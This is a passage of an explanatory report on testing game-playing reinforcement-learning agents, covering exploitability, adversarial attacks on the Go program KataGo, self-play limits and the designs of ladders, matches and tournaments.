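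Many players, however, enjoy having a strong program around. During OpenAI Five's public weekend, people played 35,466 games on its team, almost five times as many as they played against it. Players also learned new ideas from the 2017 bot, and other people have built their own bots on the code that Straka and colleagues published.

A site could keep most of these benefits by letting a labelled agent play rated games through the normal matchmaker while leaving it off the leaderboard. The researchers could still compute where it would have ranked, and a human player would keep first place.

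## What do live games show about an agent's weaknesses?

A ladder record averages over the people who happened to play, so an agent can have an excellent record and still lose almost every game against one particular strategy. These losses barely lower the average while few people know the strategy.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against ordinary play but only 10% against one line of play. If one opponent in a hundred knows the line, the agent's overall win rate is

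$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 94\%.$$

If half the opponents know it, the rate is 52.5%, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

The agent's exploitability, the expected result of the best possible opponent against it, is the same in both cases. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who wins 90% of the time averages 0.8, so the exploitability is at least 0.8. More generally, let $q_j$ be the share of games in which the opponent uses style $j$, and $p_j$ the agent's win rate in those games. Then

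$$\bar p = \sum_j q_j\,p_j, \qquad \mathcal{E} \ge 1 - 2\min_j p_j.$$

The win rate $\bar p$ depends on which players the agent faces. Live games also give a lower bound on the exploitability $\mathcal{E}$, set by the most effective style anyone has tried against the agent. A style that nobody has tried could be more effective.

If 1% of opponents knew a strategy that beats the agent, it would come up about eleven times in 1,147 games and cause about ten losses. The agent's overall win rate would fall by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from bad luck.

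In a symmetric game, exploitability can't be negative, because an opponent could always play a copy of the agent and break even. A ladder record is therefore evidence of exploitability only if some opponent reliably wins more than half of their games against the agent. Nobody did this against the 2026 agent, but it could still be highly exploitable.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) observe that in complex games, agents with low exploitability tend to win reliably against real opponents. But an agent that wins reliably against real opponents does not necessarily have low exploitability.

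### An agent that only attacked

The all-out attacking agent trained with plain self-play in 2025 reached the top 100 despite a known weakness. Most of the players it passed evidently couldn't defend well enough against it, and its rating stopped rising when the matchmaker began to pair it with players who could.

A simulator test against the wrong opponent would also have missed the fault. In Straka and Schmid's simulator games, the attacker won 68.8% of its games against the agent that only imitated people, and the version with reward shaping won 73.6% against the same imitator. These results put the two about 41 Elo points apart, so the shaped agent would be expected to win 56% of their games against each other, but it won 71.9%. The attacker's fault mattered far more against the shaped agent, which built up its land and avoided risks, than against the imitator.

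*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes the attacking style as a local optimum. All-out attacks won often enough that each update pushed the agent back toward them, and learning a slower style would have meant playing it badly and losing for a while. The agent could have escaped through much more exploration, which was beyond the 2025 project's resources, or through a change to the reward. The agents trained with shaped rewards all comfortably beat the one trained without them. But each weighting of land, army and castles in the reward produced a different style, presumably with its own weaknesses.

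Discounting later rewards can also create a weakness. According to the walkthrough, an agent trained with a discount stalls when it is losing, because a later defeat carries a smaller penalty, and hurries when it is winning, taking risks that give the opponent chances to come back. An opponent who knew this could prolong a losing game and wait for a careless attack. The 2026 agent trained without a discount, so its rewards did not favor an early win over a safe one.

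### What zero v3 got wrong

Straka and Schmid also describe failures of the finished 2025 agent, which they say occurred in very few games. In two replays it moved into dead ends formed by mountains and couldn't find its way out. In a third it began capturing castles while under attack.

Straka and Schmid offer an explanation for each kind of failure. The agent didn't look ahead, and they think its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, couldn't work out distances and so treated blocked routes as open. They suspect the castle captures happened because the agent got stuck in one mode (attacking, defending or taking castles) instead of balancing all three. These are reasonable guesses from three replays, but Straka and Schmid didn't test them. They could have tested the first by giving the agent hundreds of boards with dead ends of different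 depths and checking whether it failed more often in the deeper ones.

The castle failure is more dangerous than the dead ends against a player who knows about it. An opponent can't build mountains, so the dead ends come up only when the map has them in the wrong place. But a castle purchase shows on the scoreboard, so a player who has noticed that the agent keeps buying castles under attack could wait for a purchase and then attack with their whole army.

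The 2026 agent's transformer relates distant parts of the board directly. If Straka and Schmid were right about distances, the agent should get stuck less often, but nobody has reported a test of this.

### Nobody has sorted the 201 losses

The 2026 agent lost 201 of its rated games. Straka and colleagues break these losses down by opponent and by the opponent's stars but not by cause, so their paper has no list of failures like the one from 2025. However, anyone can study the replays.

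Three people, Mithraaaa, Kongbai and shimatetsu, account for 100 of the 201 losses. They are strong players with many games, so one would expect roughly this result even if the agent had no particular weakness. The 40 losses to people with fewer than 80 stars are more suspicious, since the rating formula predicts only about ten. Underrated players and dropped connections may explain the excess, but the totals would look the same if weaker players had happened to find a flaw in the agent's play.

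A few days spent reviewing the agent's lost games could reveal its weaknesses. For each loss, a reviewer could record whether the agent was ahead in land and army 50 turns before the end, how long the stack that captured its general had been in view, and how many units were guarding the general. A long run of missing moves would point to a lost connection. The reviewer could then compare the openings of Mithraaaa's 65 wins. If forty of them began with the same maneuver, that maneuver would be worth testing.

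The network's own value output would help too, because it estimates the agent's chance of winning on every turn. Anyone with the published agent could run a lost game through it again and find where the estimate collapsed. A slow decline over 200 turns would suggest that the opponent simply played better. An estimate that stood at 95% until just before the general fell would point to a blind spot. (An army that came out of the fog by luck could produce the same picture once or twice, but not twenty times.)

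### Beating a Go program by playing badly

The clearest evidence that a very strong agent can have a huge weakness comes from Go, a board game with no hidden information. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when attacks on it began, learned by self-play and plays far better than the best people when it searches ahead.

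Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They had a new network, starting from random parameters, play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to copy KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires being able to run KataGo but not seeing its parameters. A network that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started with weak early versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as the new network improved, and gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

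The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games after 20.4 days of training on one GPU, or 0.13% of KataGo's own training. It lured KataGo into passing too early. The game ended when both players had passed, and the attacker's scattered stones in KataGo's territory cost KataGo the points there under the scoring rules it had trained with. Because one could dismiss this as a technicality, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained an attacker against this version.

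The second attacker found a much more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own. The attacker meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late. This attacker won all 1,048 test games against the modified KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best people. It still won 72% against the unmodified version examining ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

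Both attackers lose to amateurs who have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues take this as the sign of a real exploit, because a program that beat everybody would just be a better player. Experts can carry out the ring attack by hand, and it also works against other strong Go programs that the attacker never trained against.

A rating would probably not have exposed this weakness. Such an attacker would rank near the bottom of a ladder, so a matchmaker that uses ratings would rarely pair it with the top program. A person who knew the trick could keep a good rating by playing normally against everyone else, but someone would first have to find the trick.

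### Attempts to repair KataGo

The ring attack is easy to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three possible fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defense in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and added new positions as online players found them. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the old network was too focused on local patterns to follow a large ring.

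| Defense | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | New ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
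| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained ring variant | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring variant | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make the attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table, for example, won only 4% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. Each version of KataGo in the nine rounds nearly always beat the attackers it had already trained against, but it didn't generalise from them to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, which a person would handle in the same way.

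The only new kind of weakness was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer are still attacks on rings. So Go programs may have a few deep blind spots with many variants, which is more encouraging than an endless supply of unrelated ones. But training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses, so running through all the variants would take a lot of computing.

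*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers substantially reduced the ring attacker's success rate from 70.44%, though it remained vulnerable. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of their three defenses withstands an attacker that adapts. KataGo's training site announced a new and very strong large network in April 2026, but their newest target dates from May 2024, so these experiments don't show how the new network would fare.

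Gleave told Scientific American that the attackers are "still pretty weak" and that he had struggled with whether "superhuman" still fits programs that lose to them. The word can still describe a ladder result, which comes from games against people who don't know the trick, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will beat its next opponent.

### Attacks in other games

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on AlphaStar. Its training league included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others, but it is uncertain whether this leaves fewer weaknesses. Researchers tested the idea on Street Fighter, a fighting game in which both players act at once in real time. They used PPO, the algorithm that trained both Generals.io agents, to train single-purpose attackers against agents trained by three methods. *Reinforcement Learning* reports exploitability scores, where lower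 is better, of 0.96 for the left player and 0.91 for the right after ordinary self-play, 0.94 for both after league training, and 0.97 and 0.88 after PSRO, which repeatedly adds a new agent trained to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The differences are about the size of the error margins, and none of the three methods produced an agent that was hard to exploit.

Street Fighter has no fog of war, and these agents were much weaker than KataGo. Still, the result is evidence against the hope, which Tseng and colleagues mention, that PSRO by itself would find and remove attacks like the ring.

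This kind of test is also possible in games with hidden information. Lisý, one of the 2026 agent's developers, had earlier helped devise a search method that puts a lower limit on how exploitable a poker program is. Schmid, another developer, worked on approximate best response, which trains an attacker much as Wang and colleagues did. That attacker beat a copy of the chess and Go program AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when it examined 800 positions a move. So the team knew how to look for weaknesses systematically, but the paper on the 2026 agent reports no trained attacker.

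The comparison with KataGo suggests that an attack on the Generals.io agent might succeed. The agent plays its network's choice without search, and KataGo was most vulnerable when it played that way. But fog hides many of the agent's mistakes from an attacker, and half-second turns leave a person little time to carry out a delicate trick.

### Does self-play remove weaknesses by itself?

There is a good argument that self-play should remove an agent's weaknesses, because the agent always faces an opponent of its own strength that gains from its mistakes. If the agent leaves its general unguarded, its copy will learn to capture the general, and the agent will then learn to guard it. Wang and colleagues accept this argument for exploits that are easy to discover, which self-play will usually have found.

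Self-play can miss an exploit in two quite different ways.

The first problem is hidden information and simultaneous moves, which require an agent to play unpredictably. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent plays mostly rock, its copy learns to play paper, the agent then learns to play scissors, and the cycle repeats. Each new version beats the last, but none plays well. Rudolph and colleagues warn that self-play can produce a maximally exploitable policy.

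Magnetic mirror descent deals with this by slowing the chase. At each update it chooses the policy

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta}\right],$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of move $a$, $D$ measures how far one policy is from another, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the last two terms. The first term favors moves that win. The second pulls the policy toward a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, often one that plays every move equally often, so the policy stays somewhat unpredictable. The third keeps it close to the previous policy.

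PPO has rough counterparts to all three, because it usually includes a bonus for unpredictability and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that its bad reputation in games with hidden information was undeserved. They wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have 6 million to 27 million distinct situations a player can be in. In over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods performed about equally well, and four methods that were more specialised failed to beat them.

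Straka and colleagues rely on this result when they drop the pool of opponents. But it ranks training methods and doesn't show that PPO reaches zero exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues point out that four of their five games are alike, that they tried only one version of each specialised method, and that every run stopped after 10 million steps, although early experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving at that point. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a modified method with more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO and its relatives in games of similar scale, for about 5% more computing. The 2026 agent used GAE, the standard way of estimating advantages.

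The agent also departs slightly from the theory. Straka and colleagues left out the term that holds the policy near its predecessor, because training was stable without it and omitting it saved some computation. Their bonus for unpredictability started at 0.05 and had shrunk to about 0.006 by the deployed checkpoint. A small bonus is better late in training because a large one forces the agent to make deliberate mistakes. But the theory covers only policies that store separate probabilities for every situation, which a neural network does not do.

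Self-play can also miss an exploit because an agent's copies share its errors. Go has no hidden information, so cycling between strategies can't fully explain KataGo's failure. KataGo had probably met few large rings in self-play, and its copies all misjudged them in the same way, so none had a reason to build one. Suppose an attack takes twenty moves in a row that all look bad, and the policy gives each a 1% chance. The chance of playing the full sequence by accident is $10^{-40}$, so 40 billion turns of practice won't help unless part of the sequence is already rewarded. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the only cause, and they think self-play is a likely cause for this reason.

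Magnetic mirror descent addresses the first problem but does little about the second. The theoretical case for Generals.io self-play is therefore strongest for guesses that come up in every game, such as which of two threatened cells to defend, and weakest for strange positions that a stubborn person might create but two copies of the agent never would.

### Why averaging the parameters might help

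Straka and colleagues deployed an average over the last thousand or so training rounds, which might reduce exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose training cycles through three policies that each favor a different move, playing it 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. An opponent who knows the current policy can win 80% of the rounds and lose 10%, for an average score of 0.7 per round if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The average of the three policies plays each move a third of the time, so no opponent can exploit it.

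Averaging networks' parameters isn't the same as averaging their policies. The results are similar when the networks differ only slightly, as they would over a few hundred rounds, but the average of two very different networks may not play sensibly. The length of the averaging window also matters. A 200-round cycle mostly cancels out, but a 10,000-round cycle doesn't, because the average moves with it.

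Straka and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging only in games between the averaged network and the newest one. The averaged network led by 65 Elo points on average from round 4,000 onward, and by 32 at round 39,000. This lead could equally come from reduced cycling or from smoothing out noise in individual updates. Training a separate attacker against each network for the same number of hours would distinguish the two explanations. If the averaged network were less exploitable, its attacker should win less often than the other attacker, by a larger margin than the Elo difference predicts.

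Others have used the average during training. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on PPO-EMAg, which uses the averaged network as the magnet, so the policy is always drawn toward its own recent past. The 2026 agent, by contrast, used the average only after training.

### Looking for weaknesses on purpose

A trained attacker would be the most informative addition to the ladder record, and the published simulator makes it practical. Researchers would freeze the agent in one seat and train a new network in the other, rewarding the new network only for winning. Straka and colleagues saved their network every 500 rounds, so the attacker could start against an early, weak version and progress to the deployed one, as in Go. If the attacker needed 14% of the agent's 672 GPU-hours, the upper limit for the ring attacker, it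 would take about 94 GPU-hours, a quarter of what the reward-shaping experiment used.

An attacker that won 90% of its games would show an exploitability of at least 0.8. Testers should then have it play Human.exe and the 2025 agent. If it lost to them, it would have found a weakness in the 2026 agent, but if it beat them too, it might just be a stronger player. They should also repeat the games with the attacker's moves delayed by a turn. An attack that depends on perfect sidestepping every half second matters little on a ladder where people play, but anyone could copy one that depends on where to send the first large stack.

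If the attacker failed, that would be much weaker evidence. In the nine-round experiment on KataGo, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, yet the final attacker beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three had got stuck. It would be more convincing if several attackers from different starting points failed than if one failed after training for a long time.

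A second option is to pay people to look for weaknesses. Mithraaaa's 249 games were ordinary rated games, and a player who cares about their rating has little reason to lose thirty games in a row testing a strange idea. A tester could instead give strong players a private copy of the agent, unlimited practice, and a prize for any plan that wins repeatedly. At the average length of a ranked game, 100 games take about five and a half hours. A player evenly matched with the agent would win 60 or more of them about 3% of the time. With twenty such players, the chance that at least one wins 60 or more by luck is about 44%, so anyone who does should have to repeat the result in a new series. The visitors who beat the 2017 Dota 2 bot found their odd tricks during a single event, so experts with more time to practise might well find others.

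The third is to change the maps. Straka and Schmid's simulator can load a board from a text file, so a tester could build boards with deep dead ends, long detours or a general behind a single narrow gap, and have the agent play each one from both sides. Handmade boards reveal only the problems somebody has thought of. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches automatically for situations in which a fixed agent plays badly. It doesn't train an attacker, so it is fast and works with any kind of agent. In Generals.io it could also vary mid-game positions, such as where the enemy's largest stack is hidden.

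A failure on an altered map matters more if the ladder could produce that map. Dead ends occur on ordinary boards, so an agent that handles them badly loses real games. An agent that plays badly on a board that is half mountains has a gap in its training, but opponents can't exploit it because the ladder never produces such a board.

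## How does a live ladder compare with other ways of testing agents in hidden-information games?

A researcher who tests an agent on a public ladder cannot choose its opponents. Other teams have invited a champion to play a fixed number of games, offered the public a prize for beating their agent, or entered it in a tournament against other programs. These methods let testers control who the agent plays and how often it meets the same opponent, but they usually provide fewer and less varied opponents than a ladder.

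### Ladders where the server waits

Pokémon Showdown has a public ladder much like that of Generals.io, but its turns don't run on a half-second clock. Each player brings a team of Pokémon, and in older versions of the game, players see each of the opponent's Pokémon only once it enters the battle. Every turn, both players choose an attack or a switch without seeing the other's choice. The server carries out the choices together once both have arrived or a player's time has run out.

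The server waits for each player's choice, so one that arrives after 20 seconds has the same effect as one that arrives after 40 milliseconds. The board doesn't change while a player decides, and nobody needs to queue moves in advance. Players still have to guess the opponent's simultaneous choice and the hidden part of the team. The clock limits thinking time, but a program can still search many continuations before it answers, which would be difficult at two turns a second.

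*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for VGC, the official tournament format, in which each side has two Pokémon in battle at once. The agent played 75 best-of-three sets on each of two new accounts, one set at a time, against opponents who averaged about 1,320 Elo. On one account it took a median of 2.7 seconds per decision and won 44 sets. On the other it ran a larger search, took 23 seconds per decision, and won 45.

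Both accounts kept falling back to ratings between 1,350 and 1,400, and the fast version dropped out of the ladder's top 500 within ten sets. The agent's GXE, Showdown's estimate of its chance of beating a random opponent from the ladder, was 72–74%, but hundreds of accounts still ranked above it.

When the two versions played each other, the slow one, which used the larger search, won 59.6% of the games, a lead of about 68 Elo points. On the ladder, the fast version won 53.1% of its 179 individual games. If the lead had carried over to people, the slow version should have won about 62.5%, but it won 56.0% of 175. With so few games, the difference between the two ladder win rates has a standard error of more than five percentage points, so the result is compatible with either no gain or the full gain, though it is closer to no gain. Testing whether the larger search helps against people would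 have taken more than 400 games per version.

The agent's win rate did not fall from the first game of a set to the last, so its opponents don't seem to have learned much about it within a set, though three games gave them very little time. In another 83 private challenges, against people who had chosen to play it, the agent won 64% of the games. This is a higher rate than on the ladder, but the challengers may have been weaker players, which can't be checked without their ratings.

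Events on the site can disturb a ladder test. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) reports on agents that played ranked games on Showdown from late December 2024 to late March 2025. The last of them, SynRL-V2, could play under 16 sets of rules, and the researchers know of no earlier program that reached its ladder ratings in the main tiers of the older games. During the test, a weeks-long tournament required its participants, including top players, to open new accounts. Strong players with low ratings then faced the agent, and ratings in its part of the ladder fell sharply. The researchers also converted the ratings into percentiles among 14,022 active usernames, but note that many players use several names.

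*PokéChamp* (2025), which describes a Pokémon agent built on a language model, urges researchers to limit their use of the ladder and test agents against other agents instead, because AI opponents could overwhelm the people on the site and the agents' games could contaminate the data.

Both concerns also apply to Generals.io. The 2026 agent played in only 0.7% of the ranked games during its two months, but in a far larger share of the top players' games. Mithraaaa's 249 games against it were probably more than half of that player's ranked games in that period, since nobody else in the top ten played more than 403. Anyone who applied Straka and Schmid's 70-star filter to replays from spring 2026 would collect most of the new agent's games and unknowingly train a network to imitate a machine. They could avoid this by excluding the two accounts by name, if they knew about them.

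### Third place on Gravon

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army, then tries to work out the opponent's arrangement and capture the flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about $10^{535}$. The players take turns, so hidden pieces are the main source of uncertainty.

In 2022 DeepMind tested its agent DeepNash on Gravon, which DeepMind (2022) calls the world's biggest online Stratego platform. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*, DeepNash played 50 matches and then ranked third among all Gravon players since 2002. *Stratego Master* gives its win rate against Gravon's human experts as 84%, which would be 42 of the 50. With so few matches, the true rate could be from about 72% to 92%.

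People who knew the game were impressed. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the owner of Gravon recalls that many players had thought no program would ever reach the top ten. The former world champion Vincent de Boer, who had played DeepNash, expected it to do very well at a world championship. (De Boer is also one of the paper's authors.)

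Three years later, Sokota and colleagues described Stratego as a game in which projects costing millions of dollars had failed to reach the level of top humans. They evidently did not count DeepNash's third place on Gravon as reaching that level, though DeepMind had. There are reasons to side with the later view. An all-time ranking compares ratings that people earned over twenty years against different opponents, and 50 matches on a public site may include few against the handful of people who win championships. But the ranking shows that DeepNash could beat a range of strong regulars, none of whom DeepMind had picked.

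A site's rules can also keep the strongest human players out of a test. Suphx, Microsoft's program for Japanese mahjong, played more than 5,000 four-player games on the site Tenhou and reached 10 dan, close to the top of the site's ranking scale, in 2019. Tenhou reserved its highest room for people, so Suphx earned that rank without playing there.

### One champion, twenty games

Sokota and colleagues arranged a match between their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, and the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer to settle whether the agent was better than the best people. According to the project page, Niemeijer has won 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15–1, with four draws. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says on the page that margins between top players are usually very thin because both sides have to take risks.

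Twenty games were enough to show that the agent was stronger because the result was so lopsided. It won 15 of the 16 games that had a winner, and if the two players were equal, it would do at least that well only about once in 3,900 such series. If it had won 55% of the games instead, twenty would have been too few.

Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses during the series. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the agent. The size of the handicap depends on how exploitable the agent is, because a fixed strategy can still choose at random among many arrangements of its pieces. Twenty games also give a person little time to find, test and exploit a weakness. The archive has all the games, so anyone could check whether Niemeijer did better toward the end.

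The page lists no prize or fee, so Niemeijer presumably played for his reputation. Training the agent cost only a few thousand dollars, so several days of a world champion's time may be harder to get than the money for training, which would explain why arranged matches are short.

Organisers of an arranged test can also control what people know, which is very hard on a ladder. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) describes a study of Honor of Kings, a Chinese mobile game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The participants, all with more than three years' experience, played alongside different kinds of agent without knowing which. Their opponents were always the same team of agents. Each person played with every kind, so differences between people largely cancelled out. A Generals.io researcher could copy the design by having the same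 twenty people play against two agents in random order under a neutral name.

### A phone for beating the agent

Testing at a public event is a middle ground between a live ladder and an arranged match. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested an agent for the one-on-one mode of Honor of Kings against visitors to ChinaJoy 2019, a large games fair. Anyone with a rank in the game could play, and anyone who beat the agent won a $600 smartphone. The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 matches, or 99.81%.

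The prize gave people a reason to try hard and cost the organisers at most $2,400 in phones. Because it rewarded any win, it also encouraged visitors to try strange ideas. The design's weakness is that most visitors to a fair probably get only a few attempts, as most teams did during OpenAI Five's public weekend.

The agent played eight heroes, and its four losses to visitors all came with three of them. Four losses are too few to show that those three had a weakness. If visitors had been equally likely to beat each hero, the losses would still have fallen on three heroes or fewer about 59% of the time.

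The same researchers invited five active professionals to play best-of-five matches. Such short matches help the weaker player. A professional who would win only 40% of games in the long run still wins a best-of-five about 32% of the time, so the individual games are worth counting.

In real-time games, testers who leave the ladder have to decide how fast their agent may be. Agents for Honor of Kings usually respond in 193 milliseconds, somewhat faster than the typical human reaction of about 250. They observe the game after a 133-millisecond delay and take 60 more to act. In the collaboration study, the agents averaged 80.5 actions a minute and top professionals averaged 80.3. The averages are close, but as the dispute over AlphaStar showed, an average can hide fast bursts in important fights.

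Testers can also choose which version of a game the agent plays and how much of the game it has to handle. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used one version of Honor of Kings for all its experiments and limited the agent to 40 heroes, more than twice the 17 that OpenAI Five could play. Fixing the version prevents updates from changing the rules during a test, as can happen on a live server. But the results then describe that version, and people who have moved to a newer one may be out of practice at it.

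### Programs against programs

A tournament among programs gives its organisers the most control. They can play the same map twice with the sides swapped, repeat a pairing a thousand times and rerun the whole event if a machine crashes. Straka and colleagues used such tournaments to decide how to train their agent. To measure how much their filter for important positions helped, they had 120 checkpoints from 20 training runs all play one another. After 24 hours of training, the filtered runs were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of the unfiltered ones.

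Testing all 120 checkpoints on the ladder would have been impractical. At the average length of a ranked game, playing 100 games with each would have taken about 27 days of continuous play, even if an opponent were always waiting, and each win rate would still have been uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Organisers of public tournaments write rules against problems that are unavoidable on a ladder. Memorial University's rules for a StarCraft tournament allow only one entry per author or institution to prevent collusion, such as entering a second program just to lose to the first. On Generals.io, the live ratings counted the 31 games between the agent's own two accounts, although the researchers later excluded those games from their analysis.

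The StarCraft rules also let programs save files between games, so a program can record what an opponent did and prepare for their next game, as a person would. The microRTS contest's *General Rules* require entrants to publish their source code, which helps the next year's entrants prepare against the winner. That contest has separate tracks for fully visible games, games with hidden information and games with an element of chance, so a loss in one track is some evidence of which conditions are difficult for a program.

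The nearest equivalent for Generals.io is the 2026 generals.bot competition, the contest with modified rules in which Arnold came third after a week. EquiLibre Technologies and UFAL, an institute at Charles University, hosted it. A longer "marathon" phase followed and drew 157 entries. Arnold stopped working on the bot after the first phase and fell to fifth as others improved theirs.

The rule change made the contest fairer to newcomers, who would otherwise have had to beat agents with years of work behind them. It also made the results harder to use for other purposes, because no people play the modified game on a ladder and so there are no human ratings to compare the entrants with. A high place shows mainly that somebody could train a good agent quickly, which is worth measuring but isn't what the ladder measures.

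A ranking among programs also depends on which programs enter. Bhatia and colleagues reported in 2023 that Flobot consistently ranked in the top two on the Generals.io bot server, but the much stronger Human.exe plays on the main server.

### From beating programs to beating people

Rating systems like Elo let one chain results together. Write the odds that A beats B as $o_{AB}$, so that a 75% win rate means odds of 3. If skill is a single number, then

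$$o_{AC} = o_{AB} \times o_{BC}.$$

If odds multiply, an agent with odds of 3 to 1 against a program that has odds of 2 to 1 against a group of people should have odds of 6 to 1 against those people and win 86% of its games with them. The agent could then be tested without asking those people to play it.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) shows how poorly results against a shared opponent can predict a head-to-head result. It compares Pokémon agents trained with the same single team but by different methods. One agent, FP, beat another, BCFP, in 83 of 100 games, and BCFP beat a third, DO, by the same margin. Each result gives the winner odds of about 4.9 to 1. If those odds multiplied, FP would have odds of about 24 to 1 against DO and win 96% of their games, but it won only 38%.

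*VGC-Bench* also gives a reason to test agents off the ladder in some cases. An agent trained with only a few teams will meet many others on Showdown, and the testers can't control which. The ladder then measures how well the agent copes with unfamiliar teams, which is useful to know but different from how well it learned to play the ones it trained with.

Old programs are also poor tests because a good agent soon beats them every time. The one-against-one agent for Honor of Kings won 100% of its games against the company's rule-based program after about six hours of training. It took about 30 hours to reach the level of the top 1% of human players and about 70 to become comparable to professionals. Its win rate against that program therefore stayed the same for most of its training, including all its progress from strong amateur to professional.

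People also try strategies that programs rarely do. JueWu-SL, an Honor of Kings agent that learned by imitating human games, beat three other programs in 86%, 92% and 100% of their games, according to *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020). The researchers then invited highly ranked players and encouraged them to try different strategies. The human team won a game by huddling together to protect one another, without a dominant lead in kills. The agent's results against the other programs would not have predicted that this strategy was a threat.

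The inference fails in the other direction too, as with the attackers that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

An agent's wins against other programs are good evidence of how it would do against people when those programs have played people themselves and beaten them in different ways. The 2026 Generals.io agent's series against zero v3 was good evidence because zero v3 had a long record against people. The lead implied by the series matched the estimate from both agents' games against top players. If the two estimates had differed by 300 points, the one from games against people would have been more credible.

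Some teams test one agent in several of these ways. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, an agent for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm tested it against the best earlier program and against people, including the world's best player. It was significantly stronger than all of them.

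The table compares the designs for a researcher who has a finished agent and wants to know how good it is.

| Design | Control over opponents | Number of games | Timing realism | Chance of finding exploits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ladder | Very little; the matchmaker chooses from whoever is there | 50 for DeepNash, 1,147 for the 2026 Generals.io agent | Full, because the agent faces the same clock and connection as people | Fair if regulars keep coming back, poor if most people play once or twice | Cheap to run, but takes weeks or months and uses other players' time |
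| Arranged match | Testers choose the person and what that person knows | Usually few, such as 20 for Ataraxos | Up to the testers, who may have to add a reaction delay | Fair if the expert knows the agent is fixed, but short matches limit it | Several days of an expert's time, and sometimes a fee |
| Public event with a prize | Testers set an entry requirement | 2,100 at ChinaJoy | Same as for an arranged match | Good if people can return many times, since odd tactics pay | Staff, a venue and prizes |
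| Tournament among programs | Organisers decide who may enter and can rerun any pairing | As many as the computers can play | Often artificial, with a fixed time per move | Poor with ordinary entries, very good with a program trained to attack one agent | Computing, and work on the rules |
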